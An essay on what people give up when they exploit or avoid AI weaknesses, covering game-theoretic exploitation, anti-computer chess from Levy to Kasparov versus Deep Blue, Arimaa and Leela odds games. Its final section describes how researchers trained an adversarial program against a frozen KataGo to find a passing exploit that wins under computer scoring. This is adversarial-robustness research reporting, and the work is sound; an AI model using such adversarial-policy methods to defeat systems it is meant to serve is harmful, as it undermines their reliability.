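# What it costs people to change their own behaviour around the weaknesses of AI systems

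## Exploiting a weakness, avoiding a weakness, and how the cost can be counted

People who work with an AI system, or compete against one, often learn where it fails and change their own behaviour to suit. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played openings foreign to him against IBM's computer Deep Blue, because he expected it to misplay positions that its stored library of openings did not cover. When a data log is too long for a language model to read in full, an office worker might summarise it herself and give the model the summary. Kasparov gave up his usual openings to exploit a weakness he expected, while the office worker does extra work to avoid one.

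A weakness, or blind spot, is a kind of input or situation in which an AI system does much worse than it generally does. A chess program that plays badly in every position has no weakness in this sense. People exploit a weakness when they change their behaviour to trigger it and gain from it, and they avoid a weakness when they change their behaviour so as not to trigger it. The adaptation cost is what a person gives up by doing either, compared with acting as they otherwise would.

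The comparison at the end of that definition is hard to make. The cost of Kasparov's openings is the difference between the result he got and the result his normal chess would have got against the same machine, but nobody observed the second result. Cost is also separate from whether the adaptation was a good idea. An hour spent summarising a log still counts as a cost, even if the alternative was a wrong answer that would have taken a day to correct.

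### Four costs and a risk

The most obvious downside is a worse immediate result. In a game, a move chosen because the machine usually handles it badly may otherwise be a poor one, and if the machine responds well, the player is left in a weaker position. Similarly, someone who gives an AI a summary instead of the full text may leave out a detail the answer depends on.

Adaptation also takes time and effort, much of it before anyone gains anything. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) typically recorded 5 million hands of a poker program's play before computing a strategy against it, though 1 million still gave reasonable results. People find weaknesses with far less data, but they also have to look for them, test them and practise.

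Adapting to an AI system's weaknesses can also affect a person's skill. A chess player who spends months on openings that only a computer would misplay has less time to study the openings that human opponents will choose, so the skill she gains is less useful against them. She may also lose skill she already had if adapting means she stops doing part of the task.

The cost people notice least is that they stop learning where the system fails. The office worker who always summarises her logs never sees how the model handles a full one, so she gets no new evidence of whether it still fails there.

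The system can also change, and an adaptation that fitted the old version may then do nothing or do harm. People can't recover the time and practice they put into it. The size of this risk depends on where weaknesses come from, and game programs show this most clearly.

### How a game program picks a move

Chess programs of Deep Blue's generation combined search with evaluation. Before choosing a move, a program searched through its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on. The number of possible sequences multiplied with every move, so the search had to stop somewhere. Where it stopped, the program evaluated the position, estimating which side was better off from rules of thumb about things like extra pieces, pawn structure and king safety. It then worked backwards from these estimates, assuming that each side would choose its best move.

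This design has a characteristic weakness. Suppose a program looks ten half-moves ahead and its opponent starts a slow plan that pays off after sixteen. The search does not reach the payoff, so the program can detect the plan only if its evaluation picks up the early signs. A player who knows how deep the program searches and how crude its evaluation is can look for plans that both miss.

Later programs learn their evaluation. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Its neural network has two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. The search uses both to build a tree of future positions, one position at a time, and spends most of its effort on lines the network rates highly. The number of positions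 it examines per move (its "visits") measures how much it searches.

KataGo trains by self-play, which means playing enormous numbers of games against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its win estimate comes closer to the game's result. The network plays better with search than without it, so the search keeps providing better moves for the network to copy.

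Self-play removes many weaknesses during training. If one copy of the program finds a trick that beats the other, the training data soon contain both the trick and its refutation, so Wang and colleagues expected that any easily found exploit would already be gone. But self-play only corrects errors about positions that come up in its games. If nothing in training leads either copy to steer the game into an unusual kind of position, the network can misjudge it badly for a very long time. More search does not necessarily help when the evaluations at the end of each line share the same error.

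### Playing against one opponent

Game theory offers a way to quantify this. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The game's minimax value is the best average result a player can guarantee against any opponent. John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that this is also the lowest average result to which her opponent can hold her. When each player uses a strategy that secures this value, the pair of strategies is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

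A best response is the strategy that earns the most against one particular opponent, but it may do terribly against others. Exploitability measures this risk as the amount a perfectly chosen opponent could gain against a strategy, beyond the value of the game under best play. Johanson and colleagues write it as ex(σ₁) = max over σ₂ of (v₁ − u₁(σ₁, σ₂)), where v₁ is the value of the game to player 1 and u₁(σ₁, σ₂) is what player 1 earns on average when the players use strategies σ₁ and σ₂. Equilibrium strategies have an exploitability of zero.

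In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move at random a third of the time, which averages zero against any opponent. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to play paper every round. Paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round.

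Always playing paper gains 0.25 a round on average while the opponent favours rock, but it loses 1 every round once the opponent switches to scissors, which is four times as much. If q is the chance that the opponent has switched, the average result is 0.25(1 − q) − q, which is above zero only while q is below 0.2. So a player who is 75% sure that the opponent still favours rock loses on average by playing paper every time.

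A win against one opponent can be weak evidence of overall strength, because results can be non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argued that games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger, so that among experts the better player usually wins. Wang and colleagues found a large exception. They trained a program that beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, but human amateurs can beat their program. They took this circle as a sign that the program was exploiting a weakness in KataGo, since a program that beat everyone else as well would simply be better at Go.

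Nobody can compute KataGo's exploitability exactly, because Go has something like 10^172 possible positions. A successful attack gives a lower bound on how exploitable the program is, but a failed attack doesn't give an upper bound.

### Compromises

A player who suspects a weakness can exploit it partially, rather than ignore it or rely on it completely. Johanson and colleagues first showed how badly relying on it completely can turn out. They used two-player limit Texas Hold'em poker and measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750. One test opponent, a failed experimental program called A60, was very weak. A best response computed from A60's play beat it by 2,170 a hand. Despite that win, the same strategy lost 142 on average across a field of eight opponents that included A60. A near-equilibrium program won only 93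 against A60 but averaged 56 across the field.

Small changes in the opponent mattered too. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, used the same method and differed only in how long their computation had run. The best response to S1239 beat it by 106, but the best response to S1399 beat S1239 by only 75, nearly a third less. Anyone who prepares against one version of a system and then meets the next faces a similar problem.

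Johanson and colleagues' remedy, the restricted Nash response, allows for the chance that your model of the opponent is wrong. If you have studied last year's version of a program and expect the new one to play 75% of hands identically, you solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow your model with probability p = 0.75 and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts you most. At p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for values in between, no strategy that is equally or less exploitable earns more against the model.

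With p = 0.75, the method's strategy against the rock-heavy opponent is to play rock a third of the time, paper two thirds of the time, and never scissors.

| Way of playing | Average against the rock-heavy opponent | Worst case | Beats random play while the chance of a switch is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move at random | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | +0.17 | −0.33 | 33% |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | 20% |

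The middle strategy keeps two thirds of the gain with one third of the exposure, so a player who is only 75% sure can profit from it. Mixing the best response with random play works less well. Playing paper on a third of the rounds and at random on the rest has the same worst case of −0.33 but gains only 0.08. The restricted response does better because it drops scissors, the worst move against this opponent, and keeps some rock in case the opponent switches to scissors.

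The trade-off curve bends the same way in poker, and more sharply. Johanson and colleagues' restricted response to A60 won 582 against A60, about a quarter of what the best response took, and averaged a gain of 78 across the field, better than the near-equilibrium program. With restricted responses to S1239 and S1399, preparing for the wrong one cost 6 instead of 31. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough for exact calculation. It reports a restricted response that kept 46% of the available gain against one opponent at 6% of the best response's exploitability, though the trade-off varied a good deal between opponents.

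In some games, relying more on a prediction of the opponent's move adds as much to the possible loss if the prediction is wrong as it does to the possible gain if it is right. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves this for matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random does at most 1 worse per round than someone who knows exactly what the opponent will do. A player who trusts a prediction completely does as well as that person when the prediction is right, and 2 worse when it is wrong.

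*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) sets a stricter condition than a limit on exploitability: over the whole match, the player's expected payoff must never fall below the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that exploiting an opponent under this condition was impossible. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes how it can be done. An opponent gives the player a "gift" by playing something that is not a best response to an equilibrium strategy. The player stays at equilibrium while keeping a running balance of the gifts' expected value, and departs from equilibrium only as far as that balance covers the possible loss.

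This rules out the rock-heavy opponent. Every way of playing rock-paper-scissors averages zero against random play, so he loses nothing to an equilibrium player and gives no gifts, however often he plays rock. If the game had a fourth move that lost to the other three, an opponent who played it once against a random player would give away a payoff of 1, and the player could then safely play one round of pure paper.

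In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) loosened the condition slightly by letting their player accept a total expected loss that stays below a fixed amount however long the match lasts. In return, its winnings against an opponent with a fixed, exploitable strategy grow in proportion to the number of rounds, including in rock-paper-scissors. The method starts close to equilibrium, with a small weight on a learning algorithm, and doubles that weight each time the results so far suggest that equilibrium play is missing possible winnings. In 1,000 rounds of a three-card poker game against an opponent who always bluffed with a jack, equilibrium play won nothing, while the new method did about as well at first and then began to win steadily. The guarantee of growing winnings does not cover opponents who adapt, since they can return to sound play once they start losing.

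### Being wrong about the weakness

These methods need a model of how the opponent plays, and more observation does not always improve it. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) examines a widely used technique that samples a few possible strategies in advance and then weighs them by how well they fit what the opponent does. In the paper's example, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, so there is nothing to exploit. A blend of the three sampled strategies would match his play exactly, but as the rounds go by, the technique puts all its weight on the single closest sample, which wrongly has him playing rock only 20% of the time.

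It is just as easy to miss a real weakness. An opponent who keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order can be beaten every round, but looks perfectly balanced to anyone who only counts moves. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) uses this example and recommends equilibrium play until a clear weakness shows. Waiting has drawbacks too. Li and Huang tested a strict rule of this kind against 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions. At the main match length, there was never enough evidence for the rule to act on any of those errors, and the probes kept reducing its payoff.

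Li and Huang's method computes the exploitability of each complete strategy before playing it, without using the opponent model, and discards any whose exploitability exceeds a set limit. A mistaken opponent model can therefore reduce profit but cannot push the expected loss past that limit. The check requires searching the entire game, which is feasible in Leduc hold'em but not in Go.

### People, and work that is not a contest

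The theory uses equilibrium play as its baseline, but people do not play that way. MIT Technology Review's *How to Win at Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2014) describes the first large-scale measurements of human play, which revealed a pattern that opponents can exploit. Winners tended to repeat the move that had just worked, and losers tended to change theirs. According to Vice, 360 students at Zhejiang University took part, playing 300 rounds at a time. Programmers also depart from equilibrium to win more often. The essay *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* reports that its author's best programs won 60 to 65% of their matches against other people's programs and that the top programs won closer to 80%. Random play would win about as often as it lost.

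For a human player, then, "safe" has to mean something weaker. Jeary and Turrini measure safety relative to the worst case of the player's usual strategy, whatever that is. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, use a related idea called adaptation safety, which means that adapting should leave a player no more exploitable than before. This is the fairer test for a chess champion. Kasparov's normal chess was beatable too, so the test is whether the strange openings made him easier to beat than usual.

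Zero-sum theory does not cover most work with AI. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* studies games in which both sides can gain at once, and even there a player who relies too heavily on a wrong prediction can get hurt. But the office worker's language model gains nothing when she loses, and it will not switch to scissors because she has settled on paper. It may change when the developer releases a new version, but that change has no particular tendency to hurt her. A worst-case measure such as exploitability therefore overstates her danger.

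Her calculation is simpler. Suppose summarising a log takes her 20 minutes and repairing the damage from a bad answer takes three hours. Ignoring any information lost in the summary, avoiding the weakness saves time if the model would fail on more than one in nine full logs. A better model might fail on only one in fifty, and summarising would then take more time than it saves. But she can only learn the failure rate by giving the model full logs, which she has stopped doing.

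## Chess: steering the machine into positions it misjudges

Chess players of the 1980s and 1990s could test a suspected weakness more easily than the office worker can, because they could buy a chess program, set up a position it might misjudge and see how it played. Many of the failures they found came from one flaw, the horizon effect.

### The horizon effect

A program that stops searching at a fixed depth can mistake delaying a loss for preventing it. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of his own article from 1983, shows this with a position from the doctoral thesis of Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion. White has a bishop near the edge of the board that Black's pawns are about to trap, and nothing can save it. A program that looks three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player) goes wrong like this:

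1. The program tries moving the bishop back a square. Black attacks it again with a pawn, and the bishop takes the pawn. The three half-moves are up, and White seems to have won a pawn.
2. Most programs then ran a short extra search that looked only at captures. It finds that Black can take the bishop, so the program rejects the retreat.
3. The program tries pushing a centre pawn to a square where Black can take it. Black takes it, and only now does the bishop step back. The three half-moves are up again. Black's next move would be the pawn push that traps the bishop, but that isn't a capture, so the extra search skips it.
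4. One line loses a bishop and the other seems to lose only a pawn, so the program gives away the pawn.

The bishop is no safer than before. On the next turn the program delays again by giving up a rook for a less valuable piece. In another of Friedel's positions, Black wins easily by letting a rook be captured. Many programs of the time gave away four pawns in a row trying to save the rook, and only drew.

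Players could bring this about on purpose. Friedel describes a position in which White can take a knight for free but still loses against a competent opponent. Playing a popular 1983 chess computer on a low setting, he left the knight under threat and moved his king away. The computer could have won by advancing its own king. Instead it gave up two pawns to delay losing the knight, and without them it could no longer win. Friedel risked nothing by trying this, because the normal move would also have lost against good play.

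Modern programs solve these positions almost instantly. But a limited search also misses an opponent's slow plans, and strong players gained much more from that weakness.

### The methods and what each one costs

Müller and Schaeffer (2018), in *Man Versus Machine*, list the kinds of position that grandmasters looked for once programs became dangerous. One is the closed position, in which pawns block each other across the board and the pieces manoeuvre behind them. There is little to calculate. It matters more to judge where the pieces should stand when the position opens, and programs of the time did this badly. The human player gives up space and activity because his own pieces have less room too, and if the program manoeuvres well, he gets squeezed.

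Another method was to wait. David Levy, a Scottish international master, beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984 with a strategy he summed up as "do nothing but do it very well". With nothing to attack, programs often made aggressive moves that weakened their own position, and the damage added up over more moves than they could search ahead. Waiting takes time and tires the human but not the program. It can also fail to gain anything. In a 1994 playoff game, the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin steered the program WChess into an early endgame that he expected it to misplay, but it played well enough to draw.

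Some players offered pawns. Most programs of the period rarely let an advantage in position outweigh even one pawn, so they would take it and accept a weakened king or a damaged pawn structure. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalls getting out of trouble against a commercial machine in 1985 with a sacrifice it should have refused. If the program defended well, the player had given up a pawn for nothing.

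A fortress is a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break, however much extra material it has. Deeper search may not help an engine, because every line ends with the same large material lead, and counting material doesn't show that the lead is useless. In *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* (Friedel, 2020), a reader reports that the engine Rybka ran for 36 hours on a position White can draw and didn't find the answer. Friedel suggests playing such positions out, because a person may realise that the computer can never win, while the computer plays on. A player who heads for a fortress usually gives up winning chances and sometimes material, and loses if the fortress has a gap.

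The last method was to play an odd early move, which took the program out of its opening book (its stored openings) and forced it to start calculating sooner. But the human also lost the use of his own opening knowledge, and the odd move could be worse than the normal one. In 1994 Alexander Shabalov, a grandmaster, tried this against WChess on his second move. The position opened up, which suited the program, and he lost in 40 moves.

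### The specialists

The Aegon tournaments, which ran in The Hague from 1986 to 1997, give some idea of how well these methods worked. Equal numbers of people and programs took part, and every game paired a person with a program. The early human teams were local players, including some who prided themselves on beating computers. People won 53–43 in 1988 and 74–46 in 1991. The programs first won in 1993, by 98½ to 93½, and won each of the last three tournaments.

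David Bronstein, who had played for the world championship in 1951, shows how much a person could learn. In 1990, at 66, he lost to the program Hitech in 24 moves after what looks like a failed attempt to take it out of its opening book. In 1992 and 1993 he scored 11½ points out of 12 against computers. His rating by then was around 2400, low for a grandmaster, so general chess strength is unlikely to explain the whole result. He ignored much of the standard advice, preferring complicated positions to closed ones and giving up pawns to attack the king. In his 1993 win over Hitech, one of the program's rooks got stuck on a square it could never leave, which made it worth much less than usual even though the material was level.

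General rules about computers were less reliable. In 1995 Zsuzsa Polgar, soon to be women's world champion, followed the rule of simplifying into an endgame against MChess Pro, and lost. At the same event the Dutch grandmaster John van der Wiel won a closed game against Hiarcs and finished with 5½ points out of 6, although the human side lost overall.

Müller and Schaeffer warn that the line-ups changed too much from year to year for the tournaments to count as an experiment. The top score among 50 people is also partly due to luck. But Bronstein and van der Wiel each finished first twice, which is harder to explain by chance.

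Benjamin had a similar record in the Harvard Cup, an American contest between grandmasters and programs, where he won 14 games and drew five before his first loss. IBM then hired him to work full-time on Deep Blue, where he used his knowledge of how to beat programs to help fix the machine's weaknesses.

### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Kasparov had already used anti-computer play successfully. In February 1996 he lost the first game of a six-game match to Deep Blue in an unbalanced position. For game 2 he switched to the Catalan, a quiet opening, and offered pawns in return for lasting pressure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kasparov Bedevils Deep Blue With First Win*, Deep Blue gave back the first pawn but made the mistake of accepting the second offer, and Levy explained that Kasparov's plan extended beyond the computer's horizon. Kasparov won the match 4–2. The Spectator (1996)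 observed that he had to curb his attacking instincts and his love of open positions to win.

Kasparov had a similar plan for the rematch in May 1997. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, his account for TIME two weeks after the match, he describes it as the conventional wisdom: avoid early confrontations, play slowly, wait for the machine to make positional mistakes, and make no tactical errors when the climax comes. He writes that the plan worked perfectly in game 1 and never again.

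In Game 1, Kasparov played White and chose an opening meant to keep the two sides' pieces apart, according to The Independent's *Chess*. When Deep Blue suddenly opened the position, he gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, a trade that programs tended to misjudge. He won the endgame with his pawns. Schaeffer and Plaat note in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) that none of his pieces left his half of the board.

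**Game 2.** With Black, Kasparov played a passive, closed line of the Ruy Lopez. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich say in *A new era* that he picked a variation he thought Deep Blue would not have in its database. This time Deep Blue gradually restricted its opponent's play. On move 37 it passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet bishop move that shut down Black's counterplay. Kasparov thought only the best players in the world could find that move. Schaeffer and Plaat's explanation is that the machine spent about 15 minutes on it and could search deep enough to find the drawbacks of winning the pawns.

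Kasparov resigned eight moves later. Analysts on the internet soon found that he could have drawn by perpetual check (an endless series of checks), though Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* says only that the position was "possibly drawn". He explained in TIME that he had trusted the machine's calculations and assumed it would not miss such a defence. But the drawing line was slightly too long for Deep Blue's search.

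In game 3, Kasparov opened by moving his queen's pawn one square, a rare first move meant to take Deep Blue out of its library of prepared openings. He soon had a dominating position, but then he sacrificed a pawn, the players exchanged queens, and he never came close to winning. The game ended in a draw.

In game 4, Kasparov chose a defence he had never played in a tournament. The grandmaster John Nunn, annotating the game, describes the choice as more of Kasparov's anti-computer strategy. Kasparov's position was cramped at first, but Deep Blue played without a plan and he gained a large advantage. Short of time, he went into an endgame that looked winning, but he missed at least one win and drew.

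In Game 5, Kasparov failed to punish some doubtful opening moves, but got the better position after Deep Blue offered a strange exchange of queens. Many grandmasters watching expected him to win, but Deep Blue drew by perpetual check.

In game 6, with the match score level, Kasparov played the Caro-Kann, a solid defence that he rarely used against people. On move 7 he pushed a pawn to attack a white knight, which allowed a well-known sacrifice. Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn, and Kasparov's king never reached safety. He resigned after 19 moves, and Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

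People still disagree about that pawn move. Schaeffer and Plaat think Kasparov mixed up the order of two normal moves, and point to his look of horror when he realised. But in a 2018 interview quoted by Chess Programming Wiki, Kasparov said he had played the move knowingly. He expected the machine to retreat, because machines did not give up a piece for a pawn without a concrete gain in sight, and he was horrified to find that Deep Blue's team had put the sacrifice in its opening book. His expression fits either account. His own calls for some caution, because he gave it two decades after the match and it makes him look less careless. Under either account, adapting to the machine contributed to his loss, because he either made a mistake in an opening he hardly knew or bet on a weakness that Deep Blue's team had already fixed.

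### How much the strategy cost him

Kasparov's best-known comment on the match is that while he was playing anti-computer chess, he "was also playing anti-Kasparov chess". The line seems to come from *Deep Thinking*, his 2017 book with Mig Greengard, though some accounts say he wrote it during the match. A news report from the day of game 6, which survives in a repost titled *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, quotes him saying something similar: "I was playing against myself and something I couldn't recognize."

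Schaeffer and Plaat partly agree, writing that Kasparov "handicapped himself" by avoiding the positions in which he felt most comfortable. Both of his losses came in openings that his rival Anatoly Karpov played with Black and that Kasparov knew mainly from White's side. But they also believe that he played the better chess and failed to convert his chances.

Splitting the results by colour helps reconcile these views. With White, Kasparov scored 2 points out of 3. His quiet openings produced a win and two good positions that he didn't convert, so it is hard to blame them for the missing points. With Black, he scored half a point out of 3. The strategy probably hurt him here, although White has an advantage in chess anyway and three games are very few. A passive opening with Black gives up space to an opponent who already has the first move. When Deep Blue could use that space, as it could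 in game 2, Kasparov had no counterplay.

Kasparov lost the first game of the 1996 match, before he changed his approach. That game is the closest evidence of how his normal chess would have done. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, C.J. Tan of IBM recalls that Kasparov was glad of this loss, since keeping to his initial approach would have hurt him later. One game proves little, but it counts against the idea that he would have won in 1997 by playing as he normally did.

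The machine had also changed. IBM had doubled its speed and worked especially on positions that computers usually handled badly. Kasparov had no access to its recent games, and Schaeffer and Plaat say he refused to believe it could be much better than commercial programs. He therefore prepared for a different opponent from the one he met. Similarly, the poker strategies lost much of their edge against a near-copy of the program they had trained on.

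Kasparov would have tied the match 3–3 with a draw in game 2, a win in game 4 or a draw in game 6. His strategy may have lost him the match, but so may his poor finishing. His state of mind also mattered. He wrote in TIME that game 2 left a scar in his memory and spoiled his concentration for the rest of the match. Vladimir Kramnik, who later took his title, thinks Kasparov was much the stronger player but lost his nerve.

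Kasparov's wrong beliefs about the machine hurt him at least as much as the unfamiliar style did. He resigned game 2 because he overestimated the machine's calculation and, if his own account is right, lost game 6 because he underestimated its opening book.

### Kramnik and Nakamura

Kramnik had much better information when he played the program Deep Fritz over eight games in 2002. The organisers gave him a copy to practise with for several months, and its programmers had to stop changing it some time before the match. He won games 2 and 3 with patient play for long-term advantages and led 3–1 after four. In game 5 he blundered a piece. In game 6 he abandoned the patient approach and sacrificed a piece for an attack, which led to the sort of position programs defended best. Fritz defended well and Kramnik resigned, although later analysis suggested he could still have drawn. The match ended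 4–4.

His anti-computer play seems to have taken months of practice and lost him very few points. His losses came from a simple oversight and from a game in which he stopped playing that way. He did worse in a 2006 rematch. He played for quiet positions in the first five games and drew four of them, but lost the other by overlooking a checkmate in one move. Needing a win to level the match, he switched to a sharper opening in the last game and lost that too. Even with a sound strategy, he had to avoid every tactical mistake for hours at a time.

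Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, won a famous late victory in 2008 over Rybka, then the leading engine, in an internet game with three minutes per player. He blocked the position completely and shuffled his pieces. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka had extra material and evaluated its position as better, so it eventually made a bad pawn move to avoid the draw, which opened the position in Nakamura's favour.

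This was a real weakness, but one casual win is weak evidence of how often the method worked. Losing a three-minute game hardly matters, so a player can try the method many times, and people remember the time it succeeds. In serious games the same year, Vadim Milov, ranked 28th in the world, got only a draw and a loss against Rybka on equal terms.

### Arimaa: a weakness that moved

Kasparov's defeat led the computer engineer Omar Syed to invent Arimaa, a game that is played with a chess set and was designed to be hard for computers. Each side has an elephant, a camel and 14 weaker pieces. A turn consists of up to four single-square steps, and a piece can push or pull weaker enemy pieces next to it. A piece on any of the four trap squares is removed unless a friendly piece stands beside it. A player usually wins by getting a rabbit, the weakest piece, to the far side of the board.

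Wu (2011), in *Move Ranking and Evaluation in the Game of Arimaa*, counted about 16,000 possible moves per turn in that game, compared with about 35 in chess. Programs could therefore search only about three turns ahead, and the horizon effect returned. A program that was certain to lose a horse would often sacrifice a weaker piece just to delay the loss by a turn.

In *Building a World-Champion Arimaa Program* (2006), Fotland describes how opponents reacted to his fixes to Bomb, the 2004 computer champion. Weak players used to beat it by sacrificing pieces to force a rabbit through. The sacrifices stopped working after he added code that estimated how many steps each rabbit needed to reach the goal. Strong players then turned to immobilising Bomb's pieces and winning material first.

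Players could also take Bomb's camel hostage. Only an elephant can drag a camel, so a player would use her elephant to pull Bomb's camel to a trap on her side and keep it there. Bomb then had to leave its own elephant beside the trap to protect the camel, so it couldn't use its strongest piece elsewhere. Fotland added small bonuses, worth about a tenth of a rabbit, to Bomb's evaluation for keeping its camel away from the enemy elephant. This stopped strong players from dragging the camel away in the opening, but he called it "not a general solution".

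Syed then beat Bomb 8–0 in the 2004 challenge match, often by pulling weaker pieces over instead. In one game he dragged a horse onto a trap, and Bomb's elephant had to stay there to defend it. After the match, players found a way to sacrifice a piece and immobilise the elephant permanently.

People gave up less to exploit these weaknesses than Kasparov had by playing anti-computer chess. Syed's wins averaged about 55 moves, when a typical game lasts 30 to 40. But Arimaa was new, and players were still discovering how to play it well. Taking hostages became a recognised part of Arimaa strategy, so someone who practised it against Bomb was also learning the game. This also makes it hard to say how much of the human lead came from Bomb's flaws and how much from people getting better at Arimaa. Wu reports in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* that the lead lasted until 2015, when a program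 called Sharp beat three strong players 7–2 overall.

### Playing with extra pieces

No human can now expect to beat a top chess engine from the normal starting position. People still play engines at material odds, where the engine starts without one or more of its pieces. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero, which learned from self-play as KataGo did, has been much harder to beat in the versions its developers prepared for odds games.

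The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler published figures in 2024 for games in which Leela started without its queen's knight. It scored about 92% in the two fastest categories and 93% in 61 somewhat slower rapid games, against opponents with an average rating of 2389. Stronger players have done better, but not always by much:

| Player | Odds | Time per player | Score (player–Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|
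| Anonymous Israeli grandmaster, 2024 | Knight | 20 minutes, plus 5 seconds a move | 4½–5½ |
| Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | Long, near tournament pace | 4–3 with one game left |
| Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2–14 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 4½–9½ |

Kaufman adds in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a very fast match at queen odds and was surprised to lose at rook odds. The Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player with a blitz rating above 2500 to come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight (*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

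The old methods are of little use when the engine starts without a knight. The missing knight already takes both sides out of normal opening theory, and a player who starts a piece ahead has no reason to aim for a fortress. The obvious plan is to exchange pieces and simplify, but that is also the right way to use extra material against a person, so the player gives up nothing by following it and exploits no particular weakness of the engine.

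Leela makes it difficult to simplify the position. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes how the engine keeps the board so chaotic that people eventually overlook something, because the position is too complex or they are short of time. The report gives players' accuracy, a score out of 100 for how closely their moves match an engine's evaluation. No human won a game with accuracy below 97%, and some lost with accuracy above 90%.

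Benjamin is the best candidate for someone whose anti-computer experience still helps. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a post by Kaufman saying that Benjamin led 4–3 before the last game, so he could not lose the match. When Kaufman (2024) announced the match, he wrote that Benjamin had played more serious matches against engines than anyone else. But Benjamin also had far more time to think than Nakamura, which could explain his result too. Separating the two explanations would take a slow match at knight odds with an equally strong grandmaster who lacks that experience.

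## Go: how people beat superhuman programs by playing badly

Go programs are far stronger than people, but the American amateur Kellin Pelrine gave a top program nine extra stones and still won. He played moves that a competent human opponent would have punished. In chess, by contrast, most grandmasters have a real chance against Leela Chess Zero only if it gives up a piece.

### Liberties, capture and life

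In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

A group is alive if it has two separate holes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group is dead if its owner can't make two such holes or connect it to a living group. Players usually leave dead stones where they are, since capturing them takes extra moves.

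When two opposing groups are stuck against each other and neither has two holes, the group with more liberties usually survives because the other runs out first. A player who miscounts liberties can therefore lose a large group to stones that looked dead.

### Training an opponent on a frozen program

A person had beaten a top Go program before. In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his time, lost the first three games of a five-game match against DeepMind's AlphaGo and won the fourth. *Human Go champ scores surprise victory over supercomputer* (2016) reports that he struggled early, took the lead late and made AlphaGo resign after nearly five hours. He lost the fifth game, so he had not found a method he could simply repeat.

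Wang and colleagues trained a program to find an exploit that would beat KataGo almost every time. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo. Unlike an opponent in self-play, this copy couldn't learn, so the program could keep and refine any trick that worked.

The attacker trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of copying it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's replies. It could get the network's output for any position but could not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

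The attacker began with random moves and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against early, weak versions and moved it to a stronger one each time it won often enough. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they raised KataGo's search step by step, from one visit per move to 131,072.

### The passing trick

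The first attacker trained against KataGo won by ending the game early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The attacker secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, placed a few stones inside KataGo's area and passed. KataGo then passed too, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead.

The match used computer scoring rules, which remove only stones that are certain to be dead and count an empty area for a player only if no enemy stones border it. A few stray enemy stones were therefore enough to make most of KataGo's territory count for nobody. Two people would have agreed that those stones were dead and given the area to KataGo. In 250 test games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. On average, it predicted a win by 135 points just before losing by 86.

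*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit because it fails under human scoring. This does limit its practical importance. But KataGo had trained under these computer rules, and Wang and colleagues had set it to play by them, with its optional features for human-style passing switched off.

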